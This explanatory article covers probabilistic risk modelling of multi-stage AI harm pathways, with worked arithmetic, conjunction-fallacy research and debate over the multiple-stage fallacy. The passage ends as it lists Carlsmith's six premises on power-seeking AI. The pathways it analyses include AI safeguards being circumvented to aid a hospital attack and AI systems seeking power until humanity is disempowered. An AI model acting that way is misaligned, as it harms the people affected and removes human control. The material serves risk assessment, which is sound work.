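# Eliciting conditional probabilities for multi-stage AI failure pathways

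## What a chained estimate is and when the multiplication is valid

A chained estimate is a probability for a final outcome, calculated by splitting the path to that outcome into stages, assigning a probability to each stage and multiplying. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its engineers broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined these into a probability for the whole failure. Researchers now do the same for harm from AI systems. The catastrophes that concern them have not happened, so they have no past cases to count, but some of the stages leading to a catastrophe are familiar enough for an expert to judge.

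A pathway is an ordered series of events. An estimator is whoever supplies the probabilities, whether a domain expert, a forecaster or a language model, and elicitation is the structured procedure for getting probabilities from them. An estimator can also skip the stages and give one probability for the final outcome, called a direct total.

A small invented pathway shows the arithmetic. It concerns one criminal group, one regional hospital and one calendar year.

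- Stage A: the group gets past the safeguards of a commercial AI model and obtains useful help with an attack.
- Stage B: the group breaks into the hospital's network.
- Stage C: once inside, the group keeps the clinical systems down for more than a day.

An estimator puts A at 0.5, B at 0.2 if A has happened, and C at 0.4 if both have happened. The probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 per cent. In a thousand such years the group would get its help in 500, break in with that help in 100, and cause a long outage in 40.

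The rule behind this is the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The multiplication rule always holds, provided the earlier stages can all happen. By definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), the share of A cases in which B also happens. If you write every factor as a fraction like this, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving P(A and B and C). This works for any events, so multiplying is as valid for twelve stages as for three. Some critics argue that splitting an outcome into many stages makes it look improbable, an alleged mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. If they are right, the problem lies in the estimates or the list of stages, not in the rule. Errors in the estimates do compound, though. An estimator who is a fifth too low at each of three stages gets about half the correct probability, and over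 ten stages about a tenth.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

The same hospital can suffer the same outage without any AI. Suppose a group with no AI help breaks in with probability 0.04, and such a break-in leads to a long outage with probability 0.2. The year then has six possible outcomes.

| What happens in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI help, break-in, long outage | 0.040 |
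| AI help, break-in, no long outage | 0.060 |
| AI help, no break-in | 0.400 |
| No AI help, break-in, long outage | 0.004 |
| No AI help, break-in, no long outage | 0.016 |
| No AI help, no break-in | 0.480 |

A joint probability is the probability that several events all happen. A chained estimate gives the joint probability of A, B and C, which is the top row. A marginal probability is the probability of one event whatever else happens. It is 0.12 for a break-in, the sum of the four rows that contain one, and 0.044 for a long outage. A conditional probability is the probability of one event among only the cases in which another has happened. The rows with AI help add up to 0.5, and those that also have a break-in add up to 0.1, so P(B given A) is 0.2. The direction matters, because P(A given B), the share of break-ins that involve AI help, is 0.1 divided by 0.12, or about 0.83.

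Multiplying the marginals gives 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.044, or about 0.0026, which is one-fifteenth of the correct answer. The marginals for B and C are too low because they mostly reflect cases where the earlier stages did not happen, while the pathway depends on all of them happening. The product of the marginals matches the product of the conditionals only when the stages are independent, so that P(B given A) equals P(B) and P(C given A and B) equals P(C).

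Using the marginal probability can also make the total too high. Suppose the AI company notices the misuse and warns hospitals, so that a break-in has probability 0.02 after stage A and 0.10 otherwise. The marginal is then 0.06, and an analyst who uses it instead of 0.02 gets three times the correct total.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that the published literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between event probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

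Estimators sometimes condition only on the previous stage, which can be harmless. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote a three-stage formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it. The last factor can leave out existence because nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist. In the hospital case, conditioning only on a break-in does lose information, because a break-in can happen without AI help. The probability of a long outage is 0.37 given any break-in and 0.4 given a break-in with AI help. The gap is small here but could be larger with other numbers.

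### Stages that must all happen and routes of which one is enough

The hospital pathway consists of "and" stages, meaning that the group has to get through every one. The formula for n of them is a product:

P(all succeed) = P1 × P2 × … × Pn

Each factor has to be conditional on success at the earlier stages. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI write their estimate as a plain product of step probabilities, and explain separately that each one is conditional on the success of the previous steps. Readers of a chained estimate should look for such a statement, because without it they cannot tell whether the figures are conditional or marginal probabilities.

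"Or" branches are alternative routes, any one of which suffices. Say the group, with its AI help, can enter through a phishing email with probability 0.12 or through an unpatched server with probability 0.09, and tries both. It stays out only if both attempts fail, which leads to the formula

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P1) × (1 − P2) × … × (1 − Pn)

and here to 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or 0.199, which is the 0.2 of stage B. Simply adding the routes gives 0.21, because it counts twice the cases in which both would have worked.

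Unlike the chain rule, this formula assumes that the routes are independent, as Murray and colleagues state. Without independence, the answer can be anywhere from 0.12, if the server attack works only at hospitals where the phishing would have worked anyway, to 0.21, if the two never work at the same hospital.

Some alternatives exclude each other. In one example from Murray and colleagues, an intruder who wants to smuggle data out can use a covert network channel or an insider with a USB stick, but after choosing one cannot use the other for fear of exposure. They give such cases a separate "choice" gate, which takes a weighted average of the route probabilities. If the hospital's attackers get one try, and choose phishing 60% of the time and the server otherwise, the probability of stage B falls to 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 0.11. This is little more than half the "or" figure for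 the same two routes.

The "or" formula can also give the wrong answer when routes share a stage. Suppose a first stage has probability 0.5 and is followed by two routes that each succeed with probability 0.9. Each complete path has probability 0.45, and combining the two paths with the "or" formula gives about 0.70. The true total can't exceed 0.5, because neither route can succeed unless the first stage occurs. Murray and colleagues' method avoids this error by computing the shared stage directly. In this example, that means combining the two routes first, to get 0.99, and then multiplying by 0.5 to get 0.495.

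The "or" formula also covers repetition. The 4 per cent is the probability that one group causes a long outage in one year. With ten such groups acting independently, the probability of at least one long outage is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34 per cent, and the expected number of outages is 0.4. For this reason, Murray and colleagues keep the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separate from the probability that an attempt succeeds, and multiply by the damage at the end. A total is nearly meaningless without its unit (per attempt, per group, per year).

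Safety engineers draw these structures as event trees or fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard or an action may succeed or fail. The six rows of the table are the ends of a small event tree, and a chained estimate is the product of the probabilities along one path through it. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining them with "and" and "or" gates. Both suit machines whose parts and failures engineers can list in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider such classical methods a poor fit for AI systems unless significantly adapted, because these systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody listed.

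### Coherence and calibration

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Suppose the hospital estimator, after giving the three stage figures, also puts the probability that this group causes a long outage by any means at 3 per cent. The answers are incoherent because the AI-assisted route alone comes to 4 per cent, and the probability of an outage by any means cannot be lower than the probability of an outage by one particular route. Anyone can find this kind of error by checking the arithmetic, without knowing anything about hospitals.

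Passing the check is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. A second estimator might answer 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.1 per cent. These answers are also coherent, but the two estimators' products differ by a factor of forty, so at least one is badly wrong.

An estimator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about a fifth of the events it gives 20 per cent occur. Calibration can only be judged over many estimates, so no single pathway can establish it. Flood modellers can check their figures against flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues regard calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. They cite experiments in which language models gave coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risk, but note that nobody has yet shown those estimates to be accurate.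 Human experts are not a firm benchmark either, because different groups of them give different answers to the same questions.

### Who asks for such totals

Part of the demand comes from regulators. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, signatories undertake to model each systemic risk by specifying the pathways through which it might occur, and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. An estimate may be a probability distribution, a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", but the chapter does not name one, so a company can comply with or without a chained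 estimate.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* nonetheless counts these duties as a major advance, because companies have often overlooked risk modelling. But the latitude has a drawback, which is that providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Jackson and colleagues point out that California's SB 53, which concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also leaves the method largely open.

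Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the European duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Two smaller provisions of the Code matter to anyone running an elicitation for a signatory. The safety margin must allow for the limits of the assessment, for example the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and the company must record why it chose its methods.

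Analysts can also compare a total with a limit. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a model, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Scores on AI capability tests can't be compared with such a limit. Touzet and colleagues treat these scores as inputs to a risk model because the scores include neither a likelihood nor an amount of harm.

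Developers and researchers often care less about the total than about individual stages, especially bottlenecks, the steps that hold an attacker back. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least a tenth of an attack's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for it. Probabilities can also show where AI helps most. In the hospital example, AI help multiplies the chance of a break-in by five but the chance that a break-in becomes a long outage by only two, so the break-in is the place to look first. AI can add little to a stage that nearly always succeeds. Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift, the increase due to AI access, for cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85 per cent of the time, and perfect success at such a step would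 raise the total by less than a fifth.

### Where a total can go wrong

A chained estimate can go wrong in the pathway, the conditional judgements, the treatment of dependence or the final combination. The hospital pathway leaves out disgruntled employees, attacks through a software supplier and any routes nobody has thought of. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current methods may give only lower bounds because of such omissions.

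Even when the stages are right, an estimator may misjudge the probability of one. Someone asked how likely a break-in is given AI help may not really imagine the help, and may answer with something nearer the marginal probability of 0.12. Careful estimators can also miss the dependence between stages, for instance by taking one stage's figure from general crime statistics, or by overlooking a common cause, such as the attackers' skill, that makes several stages easier at once.

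Even when the estimators have answered every question, combining their answers can introduce error. For the two estimators whose totals were 4 per cent and 0.1 per cent, averaging the totals gives about 2.1 per cent. Averaging the same six answers stage by stage and then multiplying the averages gives about 1.2 per cent.

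## How people misjudge combinations of events

An estimator who gives a direct total for the hospital attack has to judge several events at once. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement since the 1950s, mostly on students and with short artificial problems. They have found that people often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts, which it can't be. This mistake is called a conjunction error.

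### Linda and the forecasters

The best-known example is the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a sketch of Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85 per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

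Professionals also misjudged combinations of events in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, for example after a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91 per cent ranked the combination of a typical symptom and a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone.

The study closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second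 estimate was more than three times the first, although an invasion of Poland was only one of many things that could have led to a suspension. The gap was smaller for a question about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, with estimates of 0.22 per cent for the fall alone and 0.36 per cent for the fall together with a dramatic price rise.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. This makes the result more relevant to AI risk, because someone who estimates the total probability directly usually sees only one description of the catastrophe, and their answer may depend on how much explanatory detail the organiser included. Adding a motive seems to be particularly effective at raising estimates. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood.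 23 per cent ranked "killed one of his employees" above drug addiction, but 50 per cent did when the finding added that the killing was meant to stop the employee from talking to the police.

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how common the error is in ordinary forecasting.

### Long series and alternatives

Even without a story, people misjudge combinations of events. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, and in two comparisons most chose the bet they were less likely to win. They preferred betting on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 per cent red (probability 0.48) to betting on drawing red once from a bag that was half red (0.50). But they preferred the single draw to betting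 on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red (0.52). Tversky and Kahneman give these probabilities in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974).

Tversky and Kahneman attribute these errors to anchoring. People start from the probability of a single draw, 0.9 or 0.1, and do not adjust it enough. They therefore overestimate the chance that every event in a likely series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971) also found overestimation in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*. They were interested in situations where success takes a correct choice at each stage, such as a journey with several changes.

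A single AI pathway requires every one of its stages to occur, whereas "a catastrophe by any route" requires only one of several pathways to be completed. If anchoring works the same way here, people will overestimate the probability of a pathway whose stages each look likely, and underestimate the overall risk when there are many routes that each look unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to underestimate risk in this way for complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential component fails.

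The bets show which option people prefer but not how far off their probabilities are. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured the size of the error in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the probability of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, or given kinds from two boxes. They overestimated the probabilities of single draws by 0.03 on average and those of pairs by 0.18. After a second round of draws, the students knew more about each event and were better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely, but they still overestimated the pairs' probabilities by 0.17.

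In a second experiment, 20 of the 41 students could see their own single-draw estimates on the screen while they judged the pairs. Their average excess was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the students who had to remember their estimates. By the last round, 8 of the 20 made conjunction errors in fewer than a tenth of their answers, but 6 made them in more than nine-tenths.

### Competing explanations

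Tversky and Kahneman attribute the Linda result to representativeness. People judge how well a description fits a mental picture and treat that fit as a probability. "Feminist bank teller" fits the sketch of Linda better than "bank teller" does, so it seems more probable. In the Poland question, the added event provides a cause rather than a resemblance, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of the effect given the cause than the probability of both together. The higher conditional probability then raises their joint estimate.

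Another explanation is that people average the parts instead of multiplying them. In the version that Nilsson and colleagues tested, the estimate for two events is

P(A and B) = β × (the lower probability) + (1 − β) × (the higher probability)

where β is a weight of at least one half, which they set at 0.8. For two independent events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.56, while the correct answer is 0.40. An average can never be lower than its lowest part, so averaging leads to a conjunction error whenever the two probabilities differ.

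Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose instead that people follow the rules of probability but with random noise. In their model, a person recalls past episodes and counts those that contain the event, but misreads each episode with a small probability d. Episodes with the event make up a share P, of which the person counts 1 − d correctly. The rest make up 1 − P, of which the person wrongly counts d. The average estimate is therefore

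P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP

This equals P when P is 0.5, and otherwise lies between P and 0.5. Noise also makes each estimate vary around its average. If the true probabilities of a combination and one of its parts are close, the estimate for the combination will sometimes be higher than the estimate for the part by chance.

The explanations differ most for long chains. Suppose an estimator gives one direct total for six stages that each have the same conditional probability. The averaging formula covers only two events, but if it were extended to six, the total would equal the probability of a single stage, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that number.

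| Direct total for six stages | Each stage 0.8 | Each stage 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.26 | 0.0007 |
| Averaging | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Noise, with d = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

If people judge by representativeness, their estimate of the pathway's probability depends on how well the six stages fit together, so representativeness alone does not predict a specific number. It does imply that adding a seventh stage could raise the estimate if that stage explained the other six, for example by giving the attackers a motive. If people instead average the stages' probabilities, adding a seventh stage of equal probability would not change their estimate.

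No single explanation fits all the evidence. Representativeness can't easily explain errors about marbles, or about imaginary aliens, which Costello and Watts cite from Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen. Averaging can't easily explain the answers to a question that Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers asked instead about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the share fell to 29 per cent. The separate probabilities were the same in both versions, so averaging them should have given the same result. In a problem about a runner, 48 per cent of students ranked a combination above both its parts, although an average of two probabilities can't be higher than both of them.

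A test in which the errors should cancel supports the noise account. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's estimates came very close to this equality on average, even though the individual estimates were biased. It is hard to see why rules of thumb would produce that result. But if noise causes conjunction errors, people whose answers are more erratic should make more of these errors, and Nilsson and colleagues found a correlation of about zero between the two. In their second experiment, the students who almost always made the error also gave the most consistent answers.

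The simplest noise model also can't produce error rates above 50 per cent. Costello and Watts argued at first that confusing features of the Linda problem had inflated its 85 per cent error rate. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2017), they count rates of 80 per cent or more as a reliable finding for some events and try to explain them with noise as well. Crupi and Tentori, in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (2016), agree with some of Costello and Watts's remarks but cite newer experiments to dispute that their noise model explains the conjunction error.

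The dispute has limited importance for someone running an elicitation because all three mechanisms can make direct estimates of a pathway's overall probability too high. Averaging and noise do this when the correct probability is low, and representativeness does it when the pathway makes a convincing story.

### Wording, understanding and money

Critics of the Linda problem have argued that the students made no mistake about probability. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean plausible. Tversky and Kahneman tested the first idea by rewording the statement so that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was also an active feminist. The error rate fell, but 57 per cent still rated the combination higher. They also asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no.

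Bets avoid the word "probable". When students chose which statement about Linda to bet on for an imaginary $10, 56 per cent picked the combination. Students also bet on sequences of coloured faces on a die, where one sequence contained the whole of another and so could not be more likely. Of those playing for a real $25, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, compared with 62 per cent of those who only imagined the prize, so real money did not reduce the error. Across later studies that used bets, or offered "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, Costello and Watts report error rates between 10 and 50 per cent. Misunderstanding therefore explains part of the original result, but a sizeable error remains.

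Changing the format of the question helped more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. With this wording, 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure than the first. Small changes brought the rate down:

| Format of the heart-attack question | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
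| Percentages, after also estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after also estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

In the replications that Costello and Watts review, 20 to 40 per cent of people typically still make the error on frequency versions of problems like Linda's, although Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggested that it should vanish once people think in frequencies. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, found almost no effect of frequency wording. Participants saw brief displays of coloured shapes, and their average answers differed by only about 0.02 depending on whether the question asked for a probability or a percentage. But Zhao and colleagues did not ask for counts, and the largest gains in the heart-attack problem came from counting individual men.

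The practical lesson is to ask for numbers of cases, and to ask about the parts before the combination. In the heart-attack problem, people saw the combination and one of its parts side by side. An estimator asked only about the combination has no part to compare it with, so asking for counts may help less.

### The pull toward even odds and equal shares

Asking about each stage separately means people don't have to combine probabilities, but they can still misjudge single events. Costello and Watts cite a large literature showing that estimates tend to be too high for events with probabilities near 0 and too low for those near 1. Noise is one possible reason. Another is that some people say "50 per cent" to mean they have no idea, as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999. An analyst can't tell such an answer from a considered judgement that the odds are even, and including it in a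 chained estimate halves the overall probability.

When people know little about a question, their estimates don't always average close to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe a study in which some Italian students estimated the probability that Milan's cathedral is taller than Notre Dame in Paris, while others estimated the reverse. Many answered 0.5, but the two averages added up to only 0.72, when they should have added up to 1 because one of the buildings had to be taller.

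When a question lists several options, people tend to start by dividing the probability evenly among them and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen described this in 2005 as partition dependence. For a stage that either happens or does not, the starting point is 50%. Suppose an estimator has to judge which way attackers will enter the hospital's network, and the options are phishing, an unpatched server and anything else. The starting point is a third for each. If the organiser splits "unpatched server" into two kinds of server, the starting point becomes a quarter for each, and the total for servers rises from a third to a half without any new evidence. The way an organiser divides the possibilities can therefore change the final estimates, and any route left off a fault tree tends to get too little probability.

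Zhao and colleagues found a related problem when they asked 557 members of the public about pairs of future events, such as a merger of NASA with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. Each person saw only one question about a given pair. The average probability people gave for the first event, here the merger, was 0.46. It was 0.43 for both events happening and 0.42 for the first happening without the second. These last two should add up to the probability of the first event, but they add up to 0.85. For five of the twelve pairs, the average for both events was higher than the average for the first event, which is a conjunction error between groups.

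In Costello and Watts's model, noise raises the sum of two such parts above the whole by d, so d would have to be 0.39 here. No average answer could then fall below 0.39, but some averages in this experiment were close to 0.2, so the simple model can't explain these answers on its own.

### Confusing a conditional probability with its inverse

In the hospital example, the probability of a break-in given AI help was 0.2, and the probability of AI help given a break-in was about 0.83. Using the second figure instead of the first would raise the total from 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. This mistake is easy to make with real data because investigators usually start from a known break-in and look for signs of AI use, so they report the share of break-ins that involved AI.

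Zhao and colleagues call such inversion a common feature of judgement, citing Eddy and Dawes and colleagues, but they found little of it themselves. In their first two experiments, each with 45 students, they showed sets of 20 coloured shapes for one second each and asked questions such as how probable it was that a shape was square if it was red. On average, the answers were closer to the correct conditional probability than to its inverse, though the difference was not always statistically significant. People may make this mistake less with shapes on a screen than with attackers and break-ins, where the two conditional probabilities are harder to picture.

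In the same experiments, students were fairly accurate when asked for conditional probabilities directly. In the first experiment, the true values were 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89, and the students' average answers were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.82. The researchers also calculated the conditional probabilities indirectly, by dividing each student's estimate for "red square" by their estimate for "red". This gave averages of 0.70, 0.93 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible. An organiser who wants P(B given A) should therefore ask for it directly rather than calculate it from estimates of P(A and B) and P(A). However, the students could see all the shapes, while an estimator judging an AI pathway has to imagine that the earlier stages have happened.

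### What carries over to AI pathways

None of these experiments used a pathway to an AI catastrophe, and most asked about only two events. The direction of the errors is more likely to apply to AI pathways than their size. When people directly estimate the overall probability of a vivid, well-explained scenario, their answer will probably be too high, as it was for the invasion of Poland. Asking them to also estimate the probability of the outcome from a bare description would show how much the story raises their estimates.

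Separate stage estimates have a different weakness. Answers too close to 0.5 understate likely stages and overstate unlikely ones, so their product can be too low or too high. If the noise model also holds for conditional probabilities, which Costello and Watts do not claim, an estimator with d at 0.1 would on average put each stage of the 0.8 chain at 0.74. Multiplying six such answers gives 0.16, whereas the direct estimate of the total would be 0.31 and the correct answer is 0.26. When a person's direct estimate is higher than the product of their stage estimates, both may be wrong.

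## Whether to split the forecast into stages

People tend to overestimate the probability of a whole pathway when they judge it directly, but judging its stages separately introduces other errors. The organisers of an elicitation must therefore choose between two flawed methods or use both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises people never to multiply the probabilities of stages. He named the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post in early 2016, using an election forecast as an example.

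### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver thought Trump would have to pass six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 0.016. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of the nomination.

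The criticism rests mainly on that gap between 25 and 75 per cent. The upset alone can't show that 2 per cent was a bad forecast, because events with that probability should happen one time in fifty. Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The clearer mistake was to assume that Trump would be no stronger after surviving four stages than he had been the previous summer. Silver certainly knew that each stage should be conditional on the earlier ones, but Yudkowsky suspects that people who suppose a surprise has happened revise their beliefs less than people who see it happen.

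Forecasters also leave out alternative paths to the outcome. If a candidate can win without passing one of the listed stages, multiplying by that stage's probability makes the final estimate too low. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a fight at the convention, unnecessary.

Yudkowsky also objects to middling answers and to the number of stages. He infers probabilities of roughly 90 and 80 per cent for the last two stages from the market price, and remarks how overconfident they would have sounded in advance. Someone who never answers above 80 per cent can't put a ten-stage outcome above 11 per cent, however likely it is. Whoever writes the list also chooses its length, so a motivated sceptic can lower the final estimate by adding stages, even if the readers supply all the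 probabilities.

Better figures for the last two stages would still have left the forecast low. Raising their combined probability from 25 to 75 per cent increases Silver's total only from 1.6 to 4.7 per cent. Much of the pessimism therefore came from the first four stages. Silver's overall estimate of Trump's odds later in 2015 was also low, above zero but considerably below 20 per cent, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. The next spring he wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Sam Wang, a rival forecaster, argues in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* that the six stages committed Silver's site to a wrong path. If so, listing the stages may have made Silver slow to change his mind.

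### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's post also attacked Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had split the chance that cryonics (freezing a body in the hope of reviving it later) will work into about 30 probabilities. Kaufman replied under a repost of the text that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative paths because every one suggested seemed much less likely. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that two friends had mostly convinced him cryonics was promising and that he lost confidence only when he made the estimate. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and evidence of whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large team in a forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time.

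Another commenter partly defended Yudkowsky. By Kaufman's figures, a person had about a 3 per cent chance of being frozen and kept frozen without mishap. If that did happen, it would probably be for a reason that also made later revival more likely, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Accounting for such explanations across 30 probabilities is daunting, and Kaufman had probably not managed it.

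Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. He agrees that Yudkowsky has noticed a real problem, but he attributes it to treating optional stages as required, or to failing to condition properly and so giving underconfident numbers. A critic of a staged forecast therefore has to say which stage is optional or which figure is too low, and can't object only to the number of stages.

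Some readers of the post objected that people are more often overconfident than underconfident. This objection is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because cautious answers at every stage can multiply to a total probability that is far too close to zero.

The same trick can also raise a forecast when an outcome is split into alternative routes. Suppose an outcome has ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 2 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent. If an estimator moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 50 per cent, to 11.6 per cent, the total becomes 71 per cent. People seldom write this calculation out. More often, they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that many routes lead to it, and leave readers to imagine a high total.

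### What middling answers do to a total

The same pull towards 50 per cent affects a chain less predictably. If an answer moves a fifth of the way towards 50 per cent, a correct probability of p becomes 0.8p + 0.1, which is also the average answer in Costello and Watts's noise model when d is 0.1. For six stages with equal probabilities, the results are as follows.

| Right answer for each stage | Answer given | Correct total | Total from the answers |
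|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 53% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.0001% | 0.0034% |

Yudkowsky is right that middling answers make the total too low when most stages are likely, but they make it too high when most stages are unlikely. Answering 0.82 for a stage whose probability is 0.9 lowers the product by 9 per cent, while answering 0.18 for a stage at 0.1 raises it by 80 per cent. One stage at 0.1 is therefore enough to offset six at 0.9. The correct total for those seven stages is 5.3 per cent, and the middling answers give 5.5 per cent.

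The number of stages also matters. Suppose the estimator pulls every answer towards 50 per cent in this way, including any direct estimate of the total probability, and splits the same outcome into a growing number of equal stages.

| Number of stages | Estimate when the truth is 50% | Estimate when the truth is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct total) | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 19% | 0.10% |
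| 20 | 7% | 0.03% |

For an outcome with even odds, every split makes the estimate worse, and enough splits will drive it close to zero, as Yudkowsky warned. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the estimate made without splitting is a hundred times too high, and splitting removes most of the error. The best number of stages in this example is about ten, because each stage then has a probability near one half and the pull toward one half barely changes the estimates. With more stages, the total becomes too low. These figures are only illustrative because nobody knows how strong the pull is for AI pathways. Still, someone who thinks a risk is tiny should expect a list of stages to improve the estimate, while someone who thinks the risk is about even should expect the same list to make it worse.

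### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented AI example is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, written while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand the world well enough to see how they could gain power over people. He splits the path to existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, into six premises:

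- Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
- Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
- Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
- High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
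- Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- Catastrophe: the loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. Several reviewers, including the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave their own figures. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), later asked a panel of them the same questions. The panel's figures are medians.

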